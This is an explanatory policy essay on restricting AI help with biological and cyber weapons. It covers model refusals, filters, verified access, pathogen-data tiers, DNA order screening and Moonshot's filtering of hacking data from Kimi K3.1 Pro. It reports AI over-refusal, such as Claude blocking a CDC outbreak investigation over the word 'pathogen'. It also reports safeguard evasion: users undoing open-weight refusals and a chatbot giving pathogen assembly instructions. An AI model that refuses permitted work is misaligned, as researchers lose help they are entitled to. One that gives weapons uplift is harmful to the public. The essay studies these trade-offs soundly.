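Under the tool argument, only people who misuse AI systems should be restricted, and applying that rule requires evidence of intent. In these five cases, Anthropic had no evidence of intent that it considered conclusive. It did have proof that the scientists had broken its regional rules, and it gave that as the reason for the bans in the venom and toxin cases.

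A test of intent also tends to miss the more capable users. Anthropic observes that openly malicious users are often unsophisticated, since a capable one can make each request look beneficial. For example, the test would catch an angry amateur who announces a murder but miss a well-equipped laboratory that disguises harmful work as vaccine research.

Even an honest answer from the scientist might not reveal a harmful purpose, because the scientist may not know about it. Thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, and Anthropic notes that most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

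A supporter of the tool argument can reply that people without proven bad intentions should be left alone. That is reasonable for a catalogue of venoms, which can't spread from person to person and may lead to new painkillers, but much less so for bird flu that scientists have adapted to mammals. People have almost no immunity to these viruses, which kill about half of people with confirmed infections, and a well-meaning laboratory can release one by accident. The tool argument doesn't cover accidents, which are a large part of the danger in research like this.

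### How safeguards decide

Because companies can rarely see intent directly, they combine several safeguards that use different evidence.

**Trained refusals** are part of the model itself. During training, the developer rewards answers that follow its written rules, so the model learns to decline some requests. The model can consider the whole conversation, including any reason the user gives, but usually can't check whether that reason is true.

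**Filters**, or classifiers, are separate programs that check questions and answers for forbidden subjects. A filter can block an exchange or pass it to a weaker model. It makes the same decision for a vaccine researcher and a poisoner who send the same words. Anthropic built its biology filter mainly to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, so it let most of the venom and toxin work through.

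In **account review**, staff look at a user's behaviour over time. They can notice that a series of harmless-looking requests forms a worrying project, or that the work will take place at a military institute. They can then ban the user or tell the authorities. To do this, the company must keep records of conversations, which reduces its customers' privacy.

With **verified access**, the company uses evidence from outside the conversation to confirm who a user is and where they work, then lets them ask questions that its filters would block for everyone else.

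When someone asks how to make a particular virus more infectious, the model may refuse. If it doesn't, a filter may block the answer. If the user keeps trying, an employee may examine the account. Verified access would let the question through if the user worked in a secure vaccine laboratory. Determined users can sometimes evade any of these safeguards.

### What the companies' rules say about public information

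*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) contains Anthropic's rules for its general-access models, and the company uses it in training. It lists eight factors for the model to consider when weighing a possible harm. One is the "counterfactual impact" of the model's action, and the example given is a request that "involves freely available information". Availability is therefore a reason to give the harm less weight, but the other factors also count, including how likely and severe the harm is and how many people it would affect.

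The document generally favours answering. Askell and colleagues call the free flow of information extremely valuable, even if some people could use it to do harm. They make exceptions where the hazard is very high, such as direct help with chemical or biological weapons, or where the user is clearly malicious. A poisoner could ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, but people also need the answer to stay safe.

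The model must never give "serious uplift" to people seeking biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could cause mass casualties, whatever the benefits. No customer can switch this rule off, and a persuasive case for breaking it should make the model more suspicious. The rule applies when the model knows it would be giving such help or thinks it quite likely. In less clear cases, the model weighs costs and benefits as usual.

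The availability argument still has some influence on this absolute rule, because "uplift" depends on what someone could do without the help. A fact from a school textbook gives nobody serious uplift. But help can break the rule even if every fact in it is public, because choosing the right facts and correcting a user's mistakes can also be serious uplift, as the dispute over Morland's article showed. A poison meant for one person falls outside the rule because it can't cause mass casualties, so availability remains a factor in the model's judgement for requests like most of those in the *Journal*'s report.

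OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for how models behave. The first version, from May 2024, came closest to adopting the availability argument as a rule. As quoted by The Verge Today, it said the assistant should not provide instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. Otherwise, the assistant should by default provide information that has reasonable other uses or is "generally easy to find online". The "or" made availability a sufficient reason to answer, even without an obvious good use. The document's example was a question about the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

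OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, so the 2024 wording is not a guide to its current rule. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the second version in February 2025, says that the model should never give detailed instructions for building a bomb. Such instructions have been in libraries for decades, so this ban is a clear exception to the availability argument. The announcement also endorses intellectual freedom, the idea that people should be able to explore and debate any topic without arbitrary restrictions. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* explains that the second version restricted information hazards but let the model transform such material, for example by summarising it, when a user supplied it.

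That exception makes sense if the danger comes from handing over the information, because the user already has it. It is harder to justify if assistance is the danger, since someone who can't understand a technical paper they already have may still gain from a clear summary.

Both companies have thus rejected the strongest form of the availability argument, that public information is always safe to repeat. This only slightly weakens the defence OpenAI made of ChatGPT's answers after the FSU shooting, because its rule on bombs concerns detailed weapon instructions and Ikner asked mostly about ordinary facts.

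### Health workers and researchers who are refused

Safeguards also stop people trying to prevent disease. Earlier in 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship. Digi.no reports that the model refused to answer questions containing the word "pathogen". If the report is right, the refusals did harm and achieved nothing, since outbreak investigators can hardly avoid the word. This is a single report, though, and Digi.no doesn't say how long the problem lasted or whether it delayed the investigation.

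There is little public data on how often this happens. In August, Anthropic cut the biology questions it passes to a weaker model by 85%, which implies that most of what the old filter caught didn't need to be caught. But that percentage doesn't show how many doctors and scientists the filter had affected, or how many it still affects.

A low overall error rate can also hide a high error rate for one group. In an invented example, a filter receives a million legitimate biology questions, including 10,000 from specialists in dangerous diseases. It wrongly blocks 2,000 questions, 1,900 of them from the specialists. The overall error rate is only 0.2%, but the specialists, whose work does the most to protect everyone else from an epidemic, have 19% of their questions blocked.

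Some wrongful refusals are deliberate. Askell and colleagues want the model to generally give people the benefit of the doubt, so a doctor can usually ask about the maximum dose of a medicine. But the model can decline a request that would be harmful enough if the user's story were false, even though the user may be telling the truth. This policy is sensible for a potential pandemic virus, because one successful liar could cause more harm than thousands of refusals. The case for refusing is weaker for a common medicine, since one liar could hurt a few people at most.

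OpenAI's executives therefore had a legitimate reason to warn against too many refusals. They also had a commercial one, because customers may leave a chatbot that often refuses their requests. Only measurements could show whether they struck a good balance. A company could, for example, ask independent scientists to judge a random sample of refused questions, then publish the share that came from ordinary research.

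### Access for verified researchers

Anthropic concluded from the venom and toxin cases that a filter can't allow all beneficial research and stop all harmful research when the two look the same. In its view, the only safe way to provide the most advanced biological help is through programmes for trusted users. Filters would still block the most dangerous material for the general public. The company says other developers have taken similar steps.

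This resembles Müller's proposal to leave dangerous knowledge to a select few, except that private companies would choose them. It would work well for the CDC, whose identity is easy to confirm. It could also make secrecy a stronger sign of bad intent, because honest researchers with a legitimate way to get access would have less reason to hide. And it would let companies ask about publications, employers and funding, as Koblentz would.

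Verification shows who someone is, but only partly what they will do. A Biopreparat scientist might have held a real post, published well and honestly believed the work was defensive. Independent researchers with harmless aims but no recognised institution would get only the restricted version.

The hardest issue is whether to restrict access by nationality. Weber wants to limit these capabilities to trusted researchers and says that Russia, China and North Korea still develop banned weapons, so their researchers should have no access. That would make it harder for a weapons programme to get expert help, but it would also exclude scientists who study local diseases. Some of them would turn to other models, including open-weight ones that no company oversees. Deciding case by case would be fairer than a national ban, but companies would struggle to verify laboratories in countries whose governments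 conceal what the laboratories do.

### Who should set the limits?

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, wants the AI industry to censor a wider range of biology, according to MIT Media Lab's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, which reproduces a *New York Times* story of April 2026. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a deadly pathogen, and it gave accurate instructions. He put the unassembled biological pieces in test tubes, and a colleague took them to a meeting at the White House. The demonstration was vivid, but Esvelt is an expert who could recognise a good answer. It also showed that he could get the materials, which supports stricter controls on suppliers.

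Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, worries about groups as well as individuals. He told the *Journal* that terrorist organisations with experts and money could use AI to analyse failed experiments and improve the next attempt. This concern is stronger than the fear that chatbots will turn complete beginners into weapon makers, because a trained group already has the laboratory skills. The scientists the *New York Times* interviewed still considered a major biological attack unlikely, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*.

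People who think companies restrict too much can point to the CDC's experience and to Koblentz's observation that the scientists in Anthropic's report were studying current threats to public health. Esvelt's wider restrictions would make those scientists' work harder. Such restrictions would be easier to justify for the few kinds of research that could start a pandemic than for biology in general, which has far more innocent users and less potential for harm.

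Other critics object to who makes the decision. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for finding and publishing its cases but warned that its efforts were voluntary and that no US policy requires companies to test leading models for biological risks that threaten national security.

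A scientist whom Claude refuses can read the general principles in its constitution, but can't appeal to a court or regulator on the basis of them. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* points out that the constitution is a means of shaping the model and doesn't bind Anthropic or make it legally liable. The law professor Yuval Shany complains that it is unclear what sources the company's more detailed guidelines draw on, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

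Thickstun's objection applies to allowing answers as much as to refusing them. OpenAI's executives made a decision for the public when they told staff that ChatGPT shouldn't refuse too often, just as Anthropic did when it tightened its filters. Legislators could take over the decisions that don't require judging each question, such as which tests a model must pass, when a company must report a threat, and how a refused researcher can appeal. A broader bill that Moran has co-sponsored would let the US government shut down models it considers dangerous to public safety. This would give a public authority the power to decide, but a power defined so loosely could be abused in the way Pogge feared vague bans on dangerous instructions would be.

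## Pathogen data and what AI models are trained on

Filters and verified access limit who can ask an AI model about dangerous viruses. Some biologists want to act earlier, by controlling the virus data used to train models. The best-known attempt to withhold this kind of knowledge, which involved two research papers on bird flu, predates modern AI and lasted about three months.

### The bird flu papers

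In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*. They had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for humans. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity what to do. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) reports that in December all 23 members voted to ask the journals to leave out key details and share them only with researchers who needed them. The board could not legally force the journals to comply, but they agreed. *Science* wanted a written government plan for getting the details to responsible scientists.

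In February 2012, 22 scientists and officials from 11 countries met at the World Health Organization and called for full publication. In March the board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its decision, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other, according to Epstein's *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (2025). Members now thought the research was less dangerous than it had first seemed. One member, Ken Berns, told Holtcamp that they had also failed to make redaction work, because there was no good international system for passing on the details and no agency would run one. *Nature* published its paper on 2 May, and the other also came out in 2012.

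The reversal is weak evidence against withholding details in principle, because much of the difficulty was practical, with the board trying to improvise a system for two papers that were already finished. Berns thought scientists and funders should consider misuse before a study starts, and a March 2012 US policy introduced reviews of government-funded projects at the proposal stage.

### Five levels of data

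*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes building the missing system in advance, and *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. More than 100 researchers had earlier endorsed a call for data controls, though not this scheme.

The proposal is mainly about specialised biology models, which resemble language models but learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Researchers usually release them with open weights, so nobody can filter users' questions or ban their accounts. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, senior author on both papers, says in the podcast interview *Bioinfohazards*, from The Cognitive Revolution, that the group chose to control data because scientists gain so much from sharing models openly.

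The scheme sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what a model could learn from it. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two systems don't correspond. Each level adds protections to those of the level below.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who gets access | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is most of biology | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
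| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Registered users | Access logs, download limits, alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics reach new hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that could infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose | A secure computing system that holds the data |
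| BDL-4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Users who pass screening beforehand | Facial recognition, fuller records of where data came from |

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". Instead of downloading the data, they would submit a program to run on isolated computers, and only results that passed a safety check could leave. A vaccine researcher could test an idea against thousands of virus variants without having a copy of the data. Models trained on the most hazardous data would also have to stay inside, because publishing them would give away much of what the controls protect.

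Some of the proposed protections don't work well yet. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that hidden marks may not survive editing or laboratory work, and that it may be impossible to keep sensitive data masked throughout a research project. Identity checks, access logs and isolated computers are already established, so a first version of the scheme could rely on them.

### Why behaviour matters more than sequence

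A genome sequence lists a virus's genetic letters but doesn't directly show how the virus behaves. Scientists have to find that out through experiments, such as measuring how well different variants evade antibodies. Results that link genes to behaviour are called functional data. They are like tasters' scores attached to a collection of cake recipes. A reader can learn from the recipes alone what cakes usually contain, but needs the scores to learn which changes make a cake better.

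Like Morland's hydrogen bomb article, functional data on a virus are valuable for what they select. They show which few of the virus's enormous number of possible mutations matter.

Scarcity is another reason to concentrate on functional data. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a National Academies report, notes that few of the millions of viral sequences in databases come with detailed measurements of infectivity or immune evasion. Even for the virus that causes COVID-19, such measurements cover only a small fraction of possible mutations. Producing more takes a laboratory, money and expertise, so there are relatively few producers to regulate. Pannu guesses that the upper levels would affect a few dozen laboratories at most, and about 99% of biological data would stay open.

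Nobody has counted how much of the data is worrying, but older surveys also suggest that the share is small. Holtcamp describes one in which researchers read 3,444 progress reports that scientists sent to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 2009 and flagged 2.9% as possibly open to misuse. That survey counted projects rather than data and covered only government-funded work.

The priority given to functional data is still partly an assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues reason that cells and bodies are too complex for a model to predict a virus's effects reliably from its genes alone. But they acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness, roughly how well a virus thrives, from sequences alone. They say the levels will need revision if sequences prove to be enough. That would be a serious problem for the scheme, because a vast number of sequences are already public.

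### New data and old copies

Bloomfield and colleagues would regulate newly created data and leave most existing public data alone. They in effect accept the availability argument for data already in circulation. High-risk data can't be recalled once they reach the open web, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. The argument doesn't apply to data that don't exist yet, because no one could get them from another source.

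How much the scheme could achieve therefore depends on how fast new data accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 useful measurements are already public and laboratories produce another 20,000 a year. After five years of perfect controls, 91% of all measurements would be protected. If laboratories produced only 1,000 a year, 33% would be. Even protecting 91% might not be enough if a model could gain most of the relevant capability from the 10,000 already public.

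The controls could also be defeated by a leak, since one careless or dishonest user can copy a data set and make it public. Pannu responds that the present default is anonymous public access, so even minor barriers would hinder lone actors and small groups. That is plausible for people with little money or patience, but such barriers would do much less to stop a government, which could also repeat the experiments in its own laboratories. Pannu thinks governments are unlikely to want a pandemic weapon anyway, because they couldn't target it and would have to vaccinate their own people secretly.

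### What happened when developers left viruses out

The scheme assumes that a model's abilities depend on its training data. That may be wrong, because a model that had learned enough general biology could perhaps make up for the missing data by itself. Two developers provided early evidence when they left out viral data to make their models safer to release.

ESM3 is a model for designing proteins. Its developers trained versions with and without viral proteins. The version trained without them did noticeably worse on virus-related tasks, such as predicting the effects of mutations, but only slightly worse on tasks involving other proteins.

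Evo 2 was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals and plants. The model predicted the fitness of human viruses poorly, and Pannu, who worked on it, describes its performance as effectively random. But the developers didn't train a second version with the viruses included, so nobody knows how well that version would have done.

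In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues published a more systematic test, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral proteins made the models worse at viral tasks and largely preserved their performance on everything else. The effect was concentrated in viruses that infect humans and grew with model size, which is encouraging because larger models are more worrying. But further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, and Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the safeguard is moderately effective but not durable.

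That conclusion weakens the case for relying on developers to filter data. Some makers of language models also filter data, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with cyberattack material for its downloadable model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The same conclusion strengthens the case for controlling access to the data, because someone who wants to restore a missing ability needs the missing data. If only a few laboratories held those data, filtering would stay effective for longer. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that limiting the data in this way would also make it safer to publish models openly.

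However, these experiments don't test the most important part of the scheme, the strictest levels, which cover functional data. They withheld sequences, most of which are public and would remain so. Bloomfield and colleagues call for experiments to establish which kinds of data contribute most to dangerous abilities. The tests also measured only predictions about viruses, and turning a good prediction into a working virus still takes tacit knowledge.

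### The National Academies' alternative

A year earlier, the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reached a different conclusion in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The report argues that risky data are hard to define because scientists can't easily tell which features of the training data lead a neural network to a particular prediction. Knowing what makes a virus more harmful, for example, is closely related to knowing what makes a viral vaccine harmless. The National Academies therefore consider it infeasible to find individual data points whose removal would prevent the dangerous prediction but keep the useful one. Developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would probably hinder research and make the models less capable.

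The Academies would rather have federal agencies pay for large, well-organised public data sets and track where data come from and how people use them. The commentary on the report explains how this could also improve security. A model can't learn what no data set contains, so the authorities could watch for new collections linking viral genes to virulence as an early sign that a dangerous ability was coming.

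Maiwald's results address part of this objection. Developers can remove viral proteins from the training data without noticeably damaging a model's work on other proteins, so the effect on the rest of biology may be small. But the objection still holds for the Academies' example, which concerns useful and harmful predictions about the same viruses. Removing enough data about human viruses to prevent a model from helping an attacker would also prevent it from helping a vaccine designer.

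Bloomfield and colleagues have a better reply, which is that they don't propose to keep the data from vaccine designers. Approved researchers could train models on all of it inside a secure environment. They would face delays, paperwork and less freedom to share the results, but their models wouldn't be permanently weaker. Both proposals would leave the great majority of data open, record where data came from and spend public money on better research systems.

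They differ mainly on timing. Monitoring can detect a new dangerous data set, but if the data set is already public, it is too late to withhold it. Monitoring would work better if scientists had to declare experiments that could produce such data before starting them, which is close to what Bloomfield and colleagues want.

### Would controls have slowed the response to COVID-19?

Early research on the COVID-19 virus is a hard case for the scheme. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), an otherwise admiring article, says that studies of how the virus entered human cells and evaded antibodies would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun to respond. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to cells. Moderna and BioNTech used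 such data to choose vaccine designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

Bloomfield and colleagues foresaw this difficulty and would lift restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a significant outbreak. The article argues that this exception would be hardest to apply early in an outbreak, when it matters most. In January 2020, a panel of experts would have had to decide whether to lift restrictions before anyone knew how far the new coronavirus would spread, and the decision might have been needed before the panel could meet.

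Pannu's account of the vaccine's history is somewhat reassuring, because designing the vaccine on a computer was very fast, while trials, approval and distribution took far longer. But these steps came one after another, so if designers had waited two weeks for permission to see the data, the vaccine could still have arrived two weeks later.

Pannu also says the designers could work so fast because years of research on the original SARS virus had shown them which protein to target. The scheme might have restricted some of that research, and an exception that begins with an outbreak can't supply studies that the rules deterred scientists from doing. But vaccine researchers are the kind of people who would have had access, and a single secure collection might have served them better than data scattered among many laboratories.

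A rule could avoid most of the delay by making the exception automatic, so that data on any newly discovered virus infecting people would be open unless the authorities decided otherwise. Some hazardous results about viruses that never caused a pandemic would then become public, and nobody could take them back. That seems acceptable for data on a virus that is already spreading, because defenders need the data at once. It doesn't seem acceptable for results from experiments that make such a virus more dangerous, which an automatic exception could leave out.

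### Who would decide

At present, developers mostly decide for themselves which pathogen data to exclude. Pannu told Axios that they have no expert guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so some make their best guess. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, Evo's developers excluded one group of viruses and ESM3's developers excluded a different selection, while the website for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, does not accept certain viral proteins. *Protein Set Transformer*, which describes a model designed for studying viruses, rates that model's risk as low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. That may well be right, but developers who want to publish a model are not the best judges of its safety.

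Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board's rules would specify which virus families, properties and amounts of data they cover, so that scientists could apply them without guessing. Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a fixed deadline. The board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Anyone could appeal a decision to an independent body, whereas a scientist can't appeal a refusal from Claude.

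The rules would also cover private laboratories. Epstein points out that the 2024 US policy on research into dangerous pathogens, like earlier policies, covered only government-funded work. Private laboratories are also where the government knows least about current experiments.

Bloomfield and colleagues draw several of these safeguards from the NIH's experience with human genetic data. NIH committees can take months to consider a request, scientists complain that some decisions look arbitrary, and appeals are difficult or impossible. The National Academies add that researchers disliked having committees made up entirely of federal employees. A Pathogen Data Board could easily develop similar problems if Congress gave it strict rules and too few staff.

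Scientists' careers could be another obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), whose author sits on university promotion committees, observes that these committees took years to start rewarding scientists for sharing software openly, and that most still wouldn't count a release with controlled access as an achievement. The remark concerns a companion plan from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation, to restrict access to the riskiest biology models, but it applies equally to data. A young scientist may well choose a topic where they can publish freely over one that involves secure computers and committees, even if the second matters more for public health.

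No American board could control foreign laboratories. Ron Atlas, a biologist, told Holtcamp in 2012 that the United States can classify only its own research. The American government had some influence over Fouchier's Dutch laboratory because it had helped pay for the work, but it has none over a laboratory that another government funds. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

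#### The comparison with health records

Supporters of the scheme often compare it with the protection of health records. In England, OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse patients' records by sending programs to the data, without seeing the records themselves. The NIH's All of Us programme, which collects health and genetic data from volunteers, sorts its data by sensitivity. Its researchers have to pass an examination and publish a description of each study, and their institutions have to sign a contract. These systems show that thousands of scientists can do useful work on data without being given a copy.

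The National Academies doubt that All of Us is a suitable template for AI training. Researchers can build a model inside the system, but they can't take it out or use the data to train one elsewhere. These limits are partly intentional for BDL-3 and BDL-4 data, but they would be a heavy burden at lower levels, where the danger is smaller and many more scientists need the data. Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that existing systems have not handled large-scale AI training, which needs much more computing power. They want Congress to pay for a shared system so that small laboratories can afford to comply.

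The reasons for secrecy are also different. Health records are private to protect patients, who can consent to sharing them. Pathogen data are closer to what Müller calls dangerous information, because no individual's consent would make them safe to publish. A leak of pathogen data could therefore be far more serious. The rules are also harder to write, because it is much less obvious which virus measurements could help cause a pandemic than whose records a medical file contains.

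### Screening DNA orders

By early December 2026, there were no reports that any government had adopted Biosecurity Data Levels. The US government had instead acted on research and materials. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) describes a policy issued in July. NIH director Jay Bhattacharya wrote that the policy treats some research as too risky to pursue and holds scientists, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting risks.

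In November the White House addressed the screening of synthetic DNA. Laboratories have long ordered custom DNA from specialist companies, and some now make it themselves on benchtop machines. Screening means checking who the customer is and whether the requested sequence matches part of a dangerous pathogen or toxin. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a US health department page, lists the open availability of genetic sequence data among the reasons for concern. The policy thus assumes that the information is public and tries to stop people from using it to make physical material.

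Screening in the United States was voluntary for years. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from government guidance in 2010 to a requirement for federally funded buyers under President Biden, which an order from President Trump set aside in 2025. The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

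- Scientists with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that an approved screening program hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions.
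- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will write the standards and test whether suppliers and screening programs meet them.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A scientist who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

The main advantage of screening, as with other controls on materials, is that it works no matter where the customer got the information. It also puts little burden on honest scientists, because they can read and publish whatever they like and most of their orders aren't flagged.

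The policy's main weakness is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports the views of three American scientists. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but is unsure whether NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt, who also wants AI companies to censor more biology, thinks the policy will make misuse harder and hopes suppliers will extend screening to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy applies only in the United States and doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use. She considers screening necessary but only one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

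Congress could close the largest gap, and bipartisan bills are pending in both houses. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes one from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June calling for a legal requirement, as did leaders of companies that make synthetic DNA. Both groups have commercial as well as public-spirited reasons to support one. Responsible DNA suppliers now compete with firms that skip the expense of screening, and AI companies have less to fear from a harmful answer if the person who reads it can't obtain the materials.

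American rules could also have effects abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep selling to the American market. Data controls create no comparable incentive, because a foreign laboratory can put a file online without selling anything.

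Screening can't entirely replace data controls, because a screening program has to recognise what is dangerous. NTI wants NIST to test these programs against AI-designed sequences, which may not closely resemble any known pathogen. To judge such a sequence, a program has to predict what it would do, which could require some of the functional data that Bloomfield and colleagues want to restrict. Developers of screening programs would therefore need approved access to that data.

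## Kimi K3.1 Pro, a downloadable model trained without cyberattack material

DNA screening does nothing against computer attacks, because a hacker doesn't need to order any materials. If the hacker uses a downloaded AI model, its developer can't filter the questions or ban the account, but it can still control the training data. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot left material about cyberattacks out of the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, and published test scores for training with and without it.

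### Assistance that anyone can copy

The usual dispute about public information is whether a company's chatbot should help people use facts that anyone can look up. An open-weight model makes that help freely available too. Like *The Progressive*'s hydrogen bomb article, the model can't be recalled once it is published. But the article's readers still had to do all the work themselves, while a downloaded model can choose the right documents, adapt them and correct its user's mistakes, on a computer that nobody else can see.

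The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates a lasting risk of misuse, because users can often undo its trained refusals and nobody can withdraw the model once it is released. Some models hardly refuse to begin with. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by the nonprofit SaferAI.

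K3.1 Pro's size offers some temporary protection. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer's memory, though people can rent larger machines. Smaller models also catch up quickly. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year or less.

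### What Moonshot removed

K3.1 Pro is Moonshot AI's earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more training, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot saw the model's hacking ability rise steadily during this training. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security exercises used in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the public release, Moonshot removed both but kept the general programming tasks.

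The company then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software. For each flaw, the model received the program's source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to take control of the program. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
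| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |

Moonshot made the weights public on 4 November.

### Why the score fell so little

The score rose by 47.7 percentage points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. It would have risen by 57.2 without the removals, so filtering prevented only about a sixth of the increase. General skill at programming and at long tasks probably produced most of the remaining increase. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security firm Irregular had already found that K3 appeared to trail the best closed models less in basic security knowledge than in working reliably through long operations. A model can become more reliable by practising ordinary programming.

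The scores don't prove that general skill caused all of the remaining increase. Moonshot's filter may have missed some security material, and K3.1 Pro probably retained more from K3's original training. A model trained without any might have scored lower.

The filter's effect also looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. How much this matters depends on what the attacker needs. The next table assumes, unrealistically, that success against one flaw is independent of success against another.

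| Attacker's task | K3 | K3.1 Pro, as released | K3.1 Pro, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit at least one of three flaws | 70% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Exploit all three | 4% | 53% | 74% |

Filtering cyberattack material out of the training data makes almost no difference to a criminal who will accept any way into a system. It hinders an attacker more if they must break through several defences in turn, but even they would do far better with the released model than with K3.

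AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company says K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This offers limited reassurance, because attackers who use a closed model have to deal with its safeguards. Moonshot's rule also lets developers release models with more hacking ability whenever a company releases a stronger closed model.

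Other open models are a better baseline. On Moonshot's test, the released version scored below DeepSeek's model, while the unfiltered version would have scored above it. Filtering may therefore have kept Moonshot from adding to what attackers could already download, at least for this kind of task.

The released model is still good at hacking. In December AISI tested it on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than those in AISI's earlier tests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it was the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5, a closed model Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network.

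### Filtering from the start

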